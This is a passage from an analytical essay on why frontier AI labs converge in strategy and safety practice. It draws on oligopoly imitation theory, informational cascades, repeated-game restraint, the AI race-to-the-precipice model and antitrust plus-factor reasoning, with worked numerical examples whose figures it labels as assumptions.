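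Imitation requires that the copier knew of the other's move before deciding on its own. Nobody can yet establish this for the two ventures of May 2026. The approach in the hospital study is to look at the design. A lab that was conforming would adopt a standard package, including parts that didn't benefit it. The two labs divided control and risk with their investors differently, which suggests that each fitted the arrangement to its own needs. Google could read about both ventures in the press but kept negotiating licenses instead. OpenAI and Anthropic did both borrow Palantir's method, but they may simply have learned from its results.

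People bring professional norms with them when they change jobs, and the labs have drawn on the same people from the start. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. An analyst can list when senior staff moved between labs and check whether a practice appeared at a lab soon after someone who had run it elsewhere arrived. But labs hire constantly, so some new arrival will precede almost any change. The analyst can therefore compare labs that hired from the team that ran the practice with labs that didn't. If both groups adopted it equally soon, the move probably did not matter. Even a clear link would not show whether the newcomer brought a standard shared by the whole profession or one rival's way of working, which would be imitation.

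Outside organizations that test models from several labs can also spread norms. METR, a nonprofit, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If an evaluator's methods are making labs more alike, the labs' test reports should converge on the topics the evaluator covers and stay different on the rest. The pressure to accept an evaluator is normative if a lab that refused would lose only the respect of other researchers, and coercive if it would lose a government contract or permission to sell its model. Coercive pressure would probably end if the government dropped the requirement.

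Tolbert and Zucker had hundreds of cities to compare, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. An analyst can partly make up for this by studying many practices instead of many companies. The analyst might choose perhaps forty practices, from bug bounties to rules on who may copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For each one, the analyst would record which labs adopted it early, which adopted it late, and whether each lab had the problem that the practice solves. If the late adopters usually lacked the problem, conformity becomes a more likely explanation. The forty results would not be independent, because the same few managers made many of the decisions, so they should count for much less than results from forty separate companies.

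## Considering rivalry and tacit coordination

Sociologists who study imitation usually treat the company that others copy as an example to learn from. In an oligopoly, an industry with a few large sellers, that company is also a competitor, and its moves change what its rivals' choices are worth. A lab may therefore follow another into a venture that it would have rejected if it were alone in the market.

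### Matching a rival to avoid falling behind

The business scholar Knickerbocker described this behavior in a 1973 book on American companies' investments abroad. He found that when one company in an oligopoly built a plant in a foreign country, its main competitors tended to follow. Hansen and Hoenen (2016), in *Global Oligopolistic Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, trace a line of research to this idea, which later scholars of international business mostly set aside.

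Knickerbocker thought followers matched the leader's moves as a kind of insurance. A follower could not tell whether the leader would save money by manufacturing locally. If it matched every move, its gains would be similar to the leader's, and both would lose about the same amount when a move failed. "Neither firm would be better or worse off," he wrote, in a passage that Head, Mayer and Ries (2002) reprint in *Revisiting Oligopolistic Reaction*.

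As with the savings and loan associations, bunching alone is weak evidence of imitation. Comparisons between industries are more useful. Flowers's *Oligopolistic Reactions in European and Canadian Direct Investment in the United States* (1976) found that foreign companies' entries clustered after the leading company had invested, and more so in more concentrated industries. Yu and Ito's *Oligopolistic Reaction and Foreign Direct Investment* (1988) compared two American industries. It found that tire makers, which were few, responded to their rivals' investments abroad, while companies in the more competitive textile industry did not. But the evidence is mixed, because a 1994 study by Hennart and Park, mentioned by Head and colleagues, found no significant effect of rivals' earlier moves on Japanese investment in the United States.

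Head and colleagues also worked out when Knickerbocker's explanation holds. In their model, several companies sell in two countries, and each decides whether to move its production abroad without knowing what production there will cost. If they knew the cost in advance, each company that moved would make moving less attractive to the others, because they would face more competition from low-cost producers. Uncertainty by itself strengthens this effect. Companies follow their rivals abroad only if they dislike risk enough to accept lower expected profits in exchange for reducing it.

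A small example shows why a company might follow a rival even when doing so lowers its average earnings. Suppose the rival has entered a new business that is as likely to fail as to succeed. A company that stays out earns 12 if the business fails and 2 if it succeeds, or 7 on average. A company that follows earns 6 if the business fails and 7 if it succeeds, or 6.5 on average. A company that cares only about the average should stay out, but one that could not survive a result of 2 should follow, giving up half a point on average to avoid falling behind.

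OpenAI and Google differ in roughly this way. OpenAI depends on new funding, so losing business customers to Anthropic for a year could do it lasting damage. Google can draw on its other businesses, and it formed no venture like the two of May 2026. That fits the theory, although Google may prefer to let consultants do the installing. The first company to make a move can also make it easier for others to follow. Once one lab has worked out a contract with private equity firms, a second lab has less legal work to do and might follow even if it doesn't fear its rival.

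### Following because others may know more

In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sort the many theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, companies follow others they believe are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, such as Knickerbocker's, they imitate to keep level with competitors or to make competition less fierce.

The purest information-based theory is the informational cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that costs one half and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person has private evidence that is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the evidence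 evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person to choose follows their own evidence. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, whatever their own evidence. The third choice therefore gives later people no new information, so they all adopt as well. Similarly, a lab may be right to copy two rivals against its own analysts' advice.

Suppose companies decide one after another, and each company's analysts are right two times out of three. The formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues give a 78 percent chance that a cascade has started after only two decisions. In a long line of companies, the eventual cascade is right 71 percent of the time. A single company's analysts are right 67 percent of the time, so agreement across the whole industry is barely better evidence than one company's opinion. Three companies that shared their analysts' findings and took a majority vote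 would be right 74 percent of the time.

Cascades are also fragile because they start from little evidence. Modest public news, such as one poor financial report, can make everyone reverse course at once. A lab that entered a business to keep up with its competitors has less reason to react to such news, because it will want to stay as long as they do.

This theory fits some decisions at frontier labs better than others. It requires that a company's payoff not depend on what the others do, which is plausible when companies choose a testing method but much less so when they race to sign up customers. It also requires that companies hide their evidence. Labs publish a good deal of research, and where they do, a widely copied mistake should be easier to correct.

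Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the job market can rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same evidence, while less able managers receive noise. Managers therefore look less able if they invest differently from the others, but merely unlucky if they fail along with everyone else. In a comment on the article, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in this model will herd even when able managers' evidence is not correlated, except in degenerate cases, so herding could be more common than Scharfstein and Stein supposed.

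For an AI lab, this means that the chief executive's interests can differ from the company's. An executive who passes up a deal that enriches two rivals will have to explain the decision to investors, while one who follows rivals into a failed strategy can point out that they made the same mistake. The same instinct can favor caution, since a head of safety who ran the same tests as every other lab has a defense after an accident. The theory should apply less to a founder nobody can fire.

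### When rivals hold back without an agreement

Imitation can also make tacit coordination easier. Companies with similar strategies can more easily guess what the others will do and notice when one does something else. Hansen and Hoenen cite a 2008 study of the cement industry by Ghemawat and Thomas, who found that the dominant producers chose similar locations to support collusion on prices.

Tacit coordination depends on companies competing repeatedly. Suppose two labs each decide, every period, whether to hold back a new model for a month of extra testing. If both hold back, each earns 10 that period. If one cheats by releasing early while the other waits, the cheater earns 15. If both release as fast as they can, each earns 6. In a single period, a lab gains 5 by cheating on one that waits. But suppose each lab holds back only as long as the other does, and after any cheating both release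 as fast as they can forever. Cheating then gains a lab 5 once and loses it 4 in every later period, so a lab that values future earnings enough does better by holding back.

Each lab then has to weigh an extra 5 now against a loss of 4 in every later period. The discount factor, *d*, measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 10 next period is worth 9 now, and 10 the period after is worth 8.1. Permanent restraint is worth 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 15 now and 6 in every later period, or 15 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

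10/(1 − *d*) ≥ 15 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9*d*, so *d* must be at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or about 0.56. The numerator is what a lab gains by cheating for one period, and the denominator is how much a cheater's earnings per period fall once its rival reacts.

If the cheating goes unseen for two periods, the cheater collects 15 twice before the race begins. The condition becomes *d*² ≥ 5/9, and the threshold for *d* rises to about 0.75. The same calculation can be used for other changes.

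| Change from the basic case | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Cheating goes unseen for two periods | 0.75 |
| Cheating goes unseen for four periods | 0.86 |
| Cheating pays 30 instead of 15 | 0.83 |
| Open rivalry pays 1 instead of 6 | 0.36 |
| Each period brings a 10 percent chance of a false alarm that starts a race | 0.62 |

Verification therefore makes restraint possible as well as catching cheaters. If an inspector halves the time before rivals learn of a skipped test, companies that would otherwise be too impatient for restraint can maintain it. A careless inspector can do harm, because a false accusation starts the race that the inspections were meant to prevent.

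A short time horizon has the same effect as impatience, because the discount factor includes the chance that the game will continue. A lab that values next period's profits at 95 percent of today's, but sees only a 60 percent chance that competition will continue in its present form, has a discount factor of 0.57. That is just high enough to sustain restraint if rivals spot cheating at once. If the lab lowers its estimate to 50 percent, its discount factor drops to 0.475 and restraint fails, even though nothing in the market has changed. When everyone knows which period will be the last, restraint fails from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so both labs will cheat then. Neither lab then has anything to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

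Passing the threshold makes restraint possible without making it likely. Two very patient labs can still race forever if each expects the other to race. The petrol chains in Perth could have coordinated their prices long before they settled on Thursdays. The same arithmetic applies to restraint that benefits the public and restraint that benefits only the companies, such as keeping prices high.

### A race with one winner

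A company can punish a rival only if the two will compete again. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race with no later round. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the contest ends when one succeeds.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

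A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. The team values winning *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that fraction is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

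The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where *μ* is 2. The percentages are the chance of a disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in all three rows of this example. But it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

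Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about capabilities as when they know more. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead under full enmity therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. It might have been more careful if it had not known how close the second team was. With low enmity and a low *μ*, though, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

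This need not contradict the repeated game, in which information helps, because the two models concern different information. Labs can sustain restraint more easily if they can see whether a rival ran its tests, but they may take greater risks if they can see how close that rival is to overtaking them. Ideally, an inspector would report whether a lab ran its tests without revealing how close it is to overtaking its rivals. That will be hard in practice, since the results of a test for dangerous capabilities also show how capable the model is.

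### Races to the bottom and to the top

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper treats a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. If one company cuts its safety work to move up the ranking, the others make cuts to recover their places, and they all end up roughly where they started, with more dangerous products.

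Drug companies also profit from being early, and Askell and colleagues ask why these companies do not race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

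"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that favor cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting others, and a large loss when everyone defects. The formula for the repeated game already includes three of these. It leaves out trust and the loss from cooperating alone because it assumes that the other company starts by cooperating.

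Both matter when a lab is unsure what its rival will do. With a discount factor of 0.8, lasting restraint is worth 50 in total and immediate cheating 39. If the rival races regardless, a lab that holds back earns, say, 2 in the first period instead of the 6 it would have earned by racing too. Holding back therefore gains it 11 if the rival also holds back and loses it 4 if the rival races, so it should hold back if it sees at least a 27 percent chance that the rival will do the same. If it would instead lose 5 in the first period by holding back alone, it would end up 11 worse off than by racing, and the chance would need to be at least 50 percent. As Mowshowitz reads its share filing, Anthropic's position is that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that expects to lose a great deal by waiting alone would say the same, whether or not it sincerely wants to slow down.

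Askell and colleagues point to two industries that tried to regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can impose penalties. Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, has no such agreement, and most observers consider it less successful. Two programs are weak evidence, but the difference is what we would expect from the repeated game, since companies in the nuclear program face both inspection and penalties.

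Competition can also push standards up. Anthropic has long spoken of a "race to the top", in which a careful lab does well and others copy it to keep up. In the repeated game, this would mean that skipping the tests has a lower payoff than running them. If customers punished a lab that released early, so that its payoff from cheating fell from 15 to 8, even a lab that cared nothing about future rounds would run the tests. But customers can only punish faults they can see. A race to the top is therefore easiest to imagine for problems such as leaks of confidential data, which a business customer would notice quickly, and hardest for precautions against a disaster that has never happened.

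### Speed, restraint, or some of each

These theories predict different kinds of convergence. Labs that expect one decisive winner should converge on speed, especially when the leaders are close together and each would hate to see the other win. Labs that match each other's releases for fear of falling behind should also converge on speed, even if none of them expects a decisive winner. Labs that expect to compete for many years, and can quickly see what the others do, can converge on restraint. A cascade can produce either speed or restraint, and a small piece of news can undo it.

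Restraint in some areas and competition in others may be the most realistic outcome. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. The threshold formula shows where restraint is likely to emerge first. Suppose skipping a test for help with biological weapons saves a lab little, so that cheating yields 11, while releasing a major model ahead of an agreed date yields 30. With the other payoffs unchanged, labs need a discount factor of only 0.2 to keep running the test, but 0.83 to keep to the date. Labs with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore run the test and race on release dates.

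Labs could also link the tests and the release dates, so that cheating on either ends restraint on both. A lab that cheated would then do so on both at once, earning 41 instead of 20 in that period and 12 in each later one. Restraint on both would require a discount factor of at least 21/29, or about 0.72. The link would let labs with a discount factor of 0.75 hold to the release dates as well as the tests, but labs at 0.6 would lose the tests too. An ambitious pact on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of AI development, could therefore put at risk some smaller habits that would have survived without it.

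An analyst can use these predictions before knowing which theory is right. If a second lab catches up with the leader, the race model implies that the leader will test less. The repeated game implies no change unless the closer contest makes cheating more profitable. In a pure cascade, the closer contest should make no difference, because nobody has learned anything new about whether the tests are worth running.

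### Where the models fit frontier labs badly

The most doubtful assumption in the race model is that there is a finish line. Frontier labs release one model after another and earn their money from repeat customers, which is closer to what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race. Askell and colleagues also note that late entrants to a market often do better than the first company, because they can learn from its mistakes. But a lab's behavior depends on what its leaders believe. A lab that expects AI to speed up AI research may act as if the finish line were near, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round.

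The race model also assumes that each gain in safety brings an equal loss of speed. Some safety work slows a release, but work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. Where safety work helps sales, competition should increase it, and the race model will overestimate the danger.

Treating the labs as identical is a problem in both models. Restraint fails if even one important company's patience falls below the threshold, so it depends on the least patient lab, and a lab that is short of cash may care much more about the next quarter than Google does. Enmity also varies between labs. Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business both sell computing power to Anthropic, so unlike OpenAI, they earn something when Anthropic grows, which should reduce their enmity toward it. A pact among the current leaders would also leave out any company that could catch up while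 they waited.

In the repeated game, a lab either cheats or does not, but real testing comes in degrees. If a lab runs every test on its list in half the usual time, its rivals may disagree about whether it has broken an unwritten understanding. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their analysis, and add that a company may defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the effect of spending too little on safety. They see some value in forgiveness for this reason. Labs that overlook a first apparent lapse are less likely to start a race by mistake, though they also give a real cheater more time.

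Finally, these payoffs include only what the companies gain or lose. In the race model, a disaster is the worst thing that can happen to a team, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. A real company can lose no more than it owns, but an accident could do far more harm than that to the public. Even a lab with no competitors might therefore take more risk than the public would want.

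## Telling the explanations apart

Members of a group often behave alike. They may be responding to one another, or they may have similar characteristics and face similar circumstances. An analyst cannot tell which from their behavior alone. The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem and explains it in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) by comparing it to a person and their image in a mirror, which move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could watch this thousands of times without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

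### The reflection problem

Manski's best-known statement of the problem is *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). In its simplest form, a member's behavior depends on their own circumstances and on the average behavior of the group. Applied to AI labs forming joint ventures, the model is

*y* = *βm* + *c*.

Here *y* is the probability that a lab forms a venture, *m* is the average of that probability across labs, *c* is the effect of the lab's circumstances, and *β* is the weight the lab gives to what the others do. If all labs face the same circumstances, *y* equals *m*, and the equation becomes *m* = *c*/(1 − *β*).

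An *m* of 0.8 could come from strong outside pressure with no mutual influence (*c* = 0.8, *β* = 0), half the pressure with a fair amount of influence (*c* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5), or a quarter of the pressure with a lot of influence (*c* = 0.2, *β* = 0.75). If the pressure eases and *c* falls by 0.1, the average falls by 0.1 in the first case, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The drops are larger in the second and third cases because each lab that loses interest makes the others less interested too.

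Differences between the labs do not solve the problem. In a working paper, Manski (1991) shows that when average behavior is the same for everyone in the data, a researcher cannot separate its effect from that of any other constant. This applies to the frontier labs because they are a single group with a single average. He also shows that a researcher who does not already know whose behavior people look to cannot discover it from data on what they do. A researcher therefore cannot determine from the companies' actions alone whether OpenAI was watching Anthropic or Palantir, for example.

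Dates help less than one might expect. The encyclopedia entry *Reflection Problem* notes that a researcher can solve the problem if the group influences its members after a known delay, but that this information is generally unavailable. Manski reviewed the studies that relied on a delay and found that some assumed a few years and others a generation, typically without evidence.

He concluded that researchers would have to keep relying on controlled experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons. Nobody can assign financial pressure to AI labs at random, and labs explain their reasons partly for the benefit of investors. But an event sometimes changes one lab's situation and not another's, and comparing the two can partly substitute for an experiment.

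### Evidence that breaks the tie

The order of events can rule out some explanations, since a lab cannot copy a plan its rival has not yet made. But moving second does not show that a lab copied, because companies under the same pressure seldom finish on the same day. For copying to be possible, the delay must be long enough for the second company to notice the first, decide and prepare. Five days after Anthropic's talks became public, Reuters reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with four investment firms. That is too little time to get so far, so OpenAI was not reacting to the news story. Axios reported that Anthropic's talks had been going on for several months, so OpenAI could still have heard about the plan privately.

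To test for imitation, an analyst needs to know when a company learned of its rival's plan because, as Manski points out, people cannot respond to group behavior they don't know about. If a board paper, a budget or a first letter to an investor showed that the company was already preparing by then, it did not get the idea from that rival. For example, if OpenAI's records showed that it had approved the venture before Anthropic contacted any investor, an analyst could rule out imitation of Anthropic. Companies rarely publish such records, but lawsuits sometimes reveal them.

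A shock that hits only one company can show whether others depend on it. When BP skipped one of its usual price increases in Perth, two rivals delayed theirs until BP moved. Nothing suggests their costs changed that week, so the delay is good evidence that they were following BP. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the US government disrupted its talks with investors. If OpenAI had been waiting for Anthropic to test the idea, it should have slowed down too, but it went ahead. This is weak evidence against imitation, since a lab trying to catch up would also have taken advantage of a rival's delay.

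Companies that abstain help show which pressure mattered. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), labs were trying to sell more to businesses to offset the cost of developing AI and to justify their valuations. Google also wanted business customers, but it could pay for AI out of its other businesses, and it sought licensing deals instead of forming a similar venture. So wanting business customers is not enough to produce such a venture, though it might be when combined with a need for outside money. Google differs from OpenAI in many other ways, so its case alone cannot settle the matter. A lab that was as short of money as OpenAI and still formed no venture would be more informative.

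Finally, an analyst can ask whether the move would have been profitable if no rival had made it too. Anthropic's venture could bring in customers whether or not OpenAI had one, and would probably have brought in more if OpenAI had not, so there is little reason to infer an agreement. But a company that raises the price of a product its rivals also sell, or holds back a finished model, will usually lose money unless its rivals do the same. It therefore probably had some reason to expect that they would, which could be a promise or experience of how they behave. American courts have been trying to distinguish agreements from this kind of expectation since the 1930s.

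### How courts infer an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone can ordinarily charge as much as it likes, but if it agrees on the price with competitors, its executives may go to prison. Conspirators rarely put their agreement in writing, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Lawyers call similar actions by competitors parallel conduct, and they call additional evidence that points to an agreement a plus factor.

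*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) traces the modern rules to a group of Supreme Court decisions that began with *Interstate Circuit* in 1939. A Texas cinema operator had written to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to set a minimum ticket price for cinemas that showed films after their first run. The distributors largely went along. The Court found enough evidence that they had agreed with one another, but added that it did not need this finding because it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part. If competitors accept an invitation that they can all see, this can therefore count as an agreement even if they never speak to each other.

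In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Supreme Court held that conscious parallelism, in which companies knowingly act alike, does not by itself amount to an agreement. A suburban cinema in Baltimore had complained that every major distributor refused to supply it with first-run films. The distributors had separate business reasons to prefer the downtown cinemas, and the Court upheld a jury's verdict in their favor.

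In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of a long conspiracy to sell below cost, drive them out of business and then raise prices. The Court held that conduct equally consistent with lawful competition and with conspiracy does not, on its own, support an inference of conspiracy. To reach a trial, the American companies needed evidence that tended to exclude the possibility that their competitors had acted independently. The Court also invited judges to consider whether an alleged conspiracy made economic sense, because a mistaken verdict could discourage price cuts.

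In *Twombly* (2007), the Court applied a similar test at the start of a lawsuit. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Court required a complaint to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, beyond parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. It was concerned that the cost of handing over documents can push companies to settle even weak cases. As a result, accusers often need good evidence before they can see the internal records most likely to contain it.

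### The guitar makers

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these rules to five makers of guitars and amplifiers in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015). Over several years, each had adopted a policy setting the lowest price at which shops could advertise its products. Customers alleged that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to do so. The retailer Guitar Center, which made nearly a third of all US sales, had pressed each manufacturer for such a policy and promised large orders in return. The customers offered six plus factors, and two of the three judges rejected all of them.

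| Alleged plus factor | The majority's answer |
|---|---|
| The manufacturers had a common motive | Any company that could profit from higher prices has that motive |
| They acted against their own interests | Each gained large orders from Guitar Center |
| They adopted similar policies at the same time | They did so over several years, under pressure from the same customer |
| The Federal Trade Commission had investigated their trade association | The law it relied on does not require proof of an agreement |
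| They attended the association's meetings | Trade associations have legitimate uses, and attendance alone does not suggest an agreement |
| Prices rose while sales fell | The figures included cheap imports, and higher costs could have had the same effect |

The majority said it would have been more persuaded by a move so dangerous to make alone that no reasonable company would make it without advance agreement. It also contrasted the case with one about text messaging, in which four companies with 90 percent of the market allegedly replaced their varied and complex prices with a uniform structure all at once, then raised prices by a third.

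Judge Pregerson dissented, arguing that the majority had considered each factor separately and never really weighed them together. He thought the price figures were perhaps the most suggestive. In 2006, for instance, the number of guitars sold fell by 9.62 percent while the average price rose by 6.13 percent. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (Leslie, 2021) makes the same criticism of federal courts generally. Leslie writes that they increasingly isolate each piece of evidence and give it no weight because it would not be enough on its own.

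This is an error in reasoning, because several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Guitar Center's pressure could explain both why the manufacturers adopted similar policies and why doing so was in their interest, so those two facts together are not much stronger evidence of an agreement than either one alone. The majority's conclusion is therefore easier to defend than its method. An AI investor or cloud supplier that demanded the same terms from several labs would be in a position like Guitar Center's.

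Courts do not always treat evidence of parallel conduct the same way. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Alleged Hub-and-Spoke MAP Conspiracy* (2015), noted that another appeals court had recently given weight to similar evidence in a case about e-books. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled against buyers who accused memory chip makers of agreeing to cut output, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2022). A year later, the court revived a case about inductors, a type of electronic component, and wrote that parallel prices need only be similar and reasonably close in time (Ninth Circuit, 2023).

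### Ranking the evidence

Kovacic and colleagues complain that courts list plus factors without saying how much each is worth. They propose measuring a factor's strength by its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if there is a secret agreement, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is not. A factor with a ratio of 1 tells us nothing. If *O* is the odds against an agreement before considering the factor and *S* is the factor's strength, the probability of an agreement afterwards is

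1/(1 + *O*/*S*).

One example starts with odds of 3 to 1 against a cartel. Suppose companies that sell an identical product all stop rewarding their sales staff for winning market share and start rewarding them for keeping prices high. If 15 percent of cartels do this, but only one in a thousand groups of honest competitors, the change is 150 times as likely in a cartel, and the probability of a cartel rises from 25 to 98 percent. Stable market shares are much weaker evidence. If they appear in two-thirds of cartels and one-fifth of competitive markets, they are 3.3 times as likely in a cartel, and the probability rises only from 25 to 53 percent.

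The behavior in the sales-staff example is uncommon in both groups, but it is strong evidence because honest competitors almost never do it. A company that gave up market share on its own would lose customers to its rivals. Kovacic and colleagues call this kind of evidence a super plus factor. Starting from even odds, one factor of strength 10 raises the probability above 90 percent. Passing 90 percent with weaker factors would take two independent factors of strength 4, three of strength 3, or four of strength 2.

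A factor's strength also depends on the industry. Machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run around the clock at a single speed, so producers' shares of output hardly change whether or not they are colluding. Vitamin production varies more, so stable shares there are more suspicious. Researchers can't measure a factor's strength by counting how often it appears among convicted cartels, because that count leaves out how often it appears among honest companies. Cartels that get caught may also differ from those that don't.

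Two "super plus factors", the kinds of evidence that most strongly suggest collusion, could apply to AI labs. One is detailed knowledge of a rival's sales or production that the rival had no reason to share. The other is a transaction between competitors with no real business purpose, because it may be a disguised payment. Anthropic's purchases of computing power from Google do not qualify, since Anthropic plainly needs it, though a price far above the market rate would be harder to explain.

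### What a court does not ask

A court in such a case asks whether the companies agreed, not what their incentives were. It therefore treats common pressure, imitation and tacit coordination alike, as ways companies can act in parallel without agreeing. The judges in the guitar case explained the manufacturers' incentives only to show that the alleged conduct had an innocent explanation. They did not have to decide how much each manufacturer cared about Guitar Center's orders and how much about rival manufacturers' prices. That question matters more to someone predicting what the companies will do next.

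A dismissal also does not show that the companies acted independently. Kovacic and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court raised the standard of proof partly to offset other features of the system, such as the rule that awards successful private plaintiffs three times their losses. They calculate that requiring 90 percent certainty amounts to treating a wrongful finding of guilt as nine times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal. A forecaster has no reason to use that ratio. A 30 percent chance that the companies had an agreement would be too low to win in court but could still matter a great deal to a forecast.

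Proof of an agreement would show how the companies coordinated, but not why they wanted to or how long each would keep to it. It also wouldn't settle whether the agreement was lawful.

### An example with assumed numbers

The likelihood-ratio method can compare more than two explanations. The following example applies it to the two ventures of May 2026. **All the probabilities are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. None is an estimate from data.**

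Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, an analyst gives common pressure a probability of 0.50, imitation 0.30, tacit coordination 0.15 and an explicit agreement 0.05. Common pressure includes any demand from a shared investor or regulator. The analyst then finds that each lab held long, separate negotiations with its own investors, and has to judge how probable that evidence would be under each explanation.

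| Explanation | Assumed prior | Assumed likelihood of the evidence | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pressure | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Imitation | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Tacit coordination | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Agreement | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.33, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors, the probabilities of each explanation given the evidence. The likelihood for imitation is low because a lab that copied a rival's finished venture would probably have started late and moved quickly. The likelihood for an agreement is fairly high because two labs that had secretly agreed to form ventures would still have had to negotiate with investors separately.

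The probability of an agreement therefore rises slightly, from 5 to 6 percent, because the evidence counts heavily against imitation and tacit coordination, even though nothing about separate negotiations suggests a conspiracy. If the analyst had started with 80 percent for common pressure, 10 percent for imitation, and 5 percent each for tacit coordination and an agreement, the same evidence would have lowered the probability of an agreement from 5 to about 4.5 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on which innocent explanations are the serious alternatives, and an analyst who asks only whether there was an agreement can miss this.

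The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Common pressure | Imitation | Tacit coordination | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| All four priors are 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Priors for common pressure and imitation trade places | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood under imitation is 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

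Common pressure is the most probable explanation in every row, but its probability ranges from 0.42 to 0.76, and an analyst should report that range along with the top explanation. In his 2006 lecture, Manski similarly advises researchers to begin with what the data show under weak assumptions, then add stronger ones and see how much each narrows the answer. He also warns that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger.

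The last row matters most because it describes a gap in the record. If OpenAI heard privately about Anthropic's plan early, it could have copied the idea and still negotiated for months. Long negotiations would then be as likely under imitation as under common pressure, so they could not help separate the two explanations. Learning when OpenAI's talks began, and what OpenAI knew at the time, would be more useful than any further detail about the deals.

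Equal priors also raise the probability of an agreement from 6 to 33 percent. They aren't neutral, because they assume that a secret agreement is as common as ordinary commercial pressure. Strong evidence would make the choice of prior matter less. Suppose an analyst who had reached 6 percent then found a message in which one lab told the other its launch plans. If such a message were 50 times as likely under an agreement as under any other explanation, the probability of an agreement would rise to 76 percent.

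### Common mistakes

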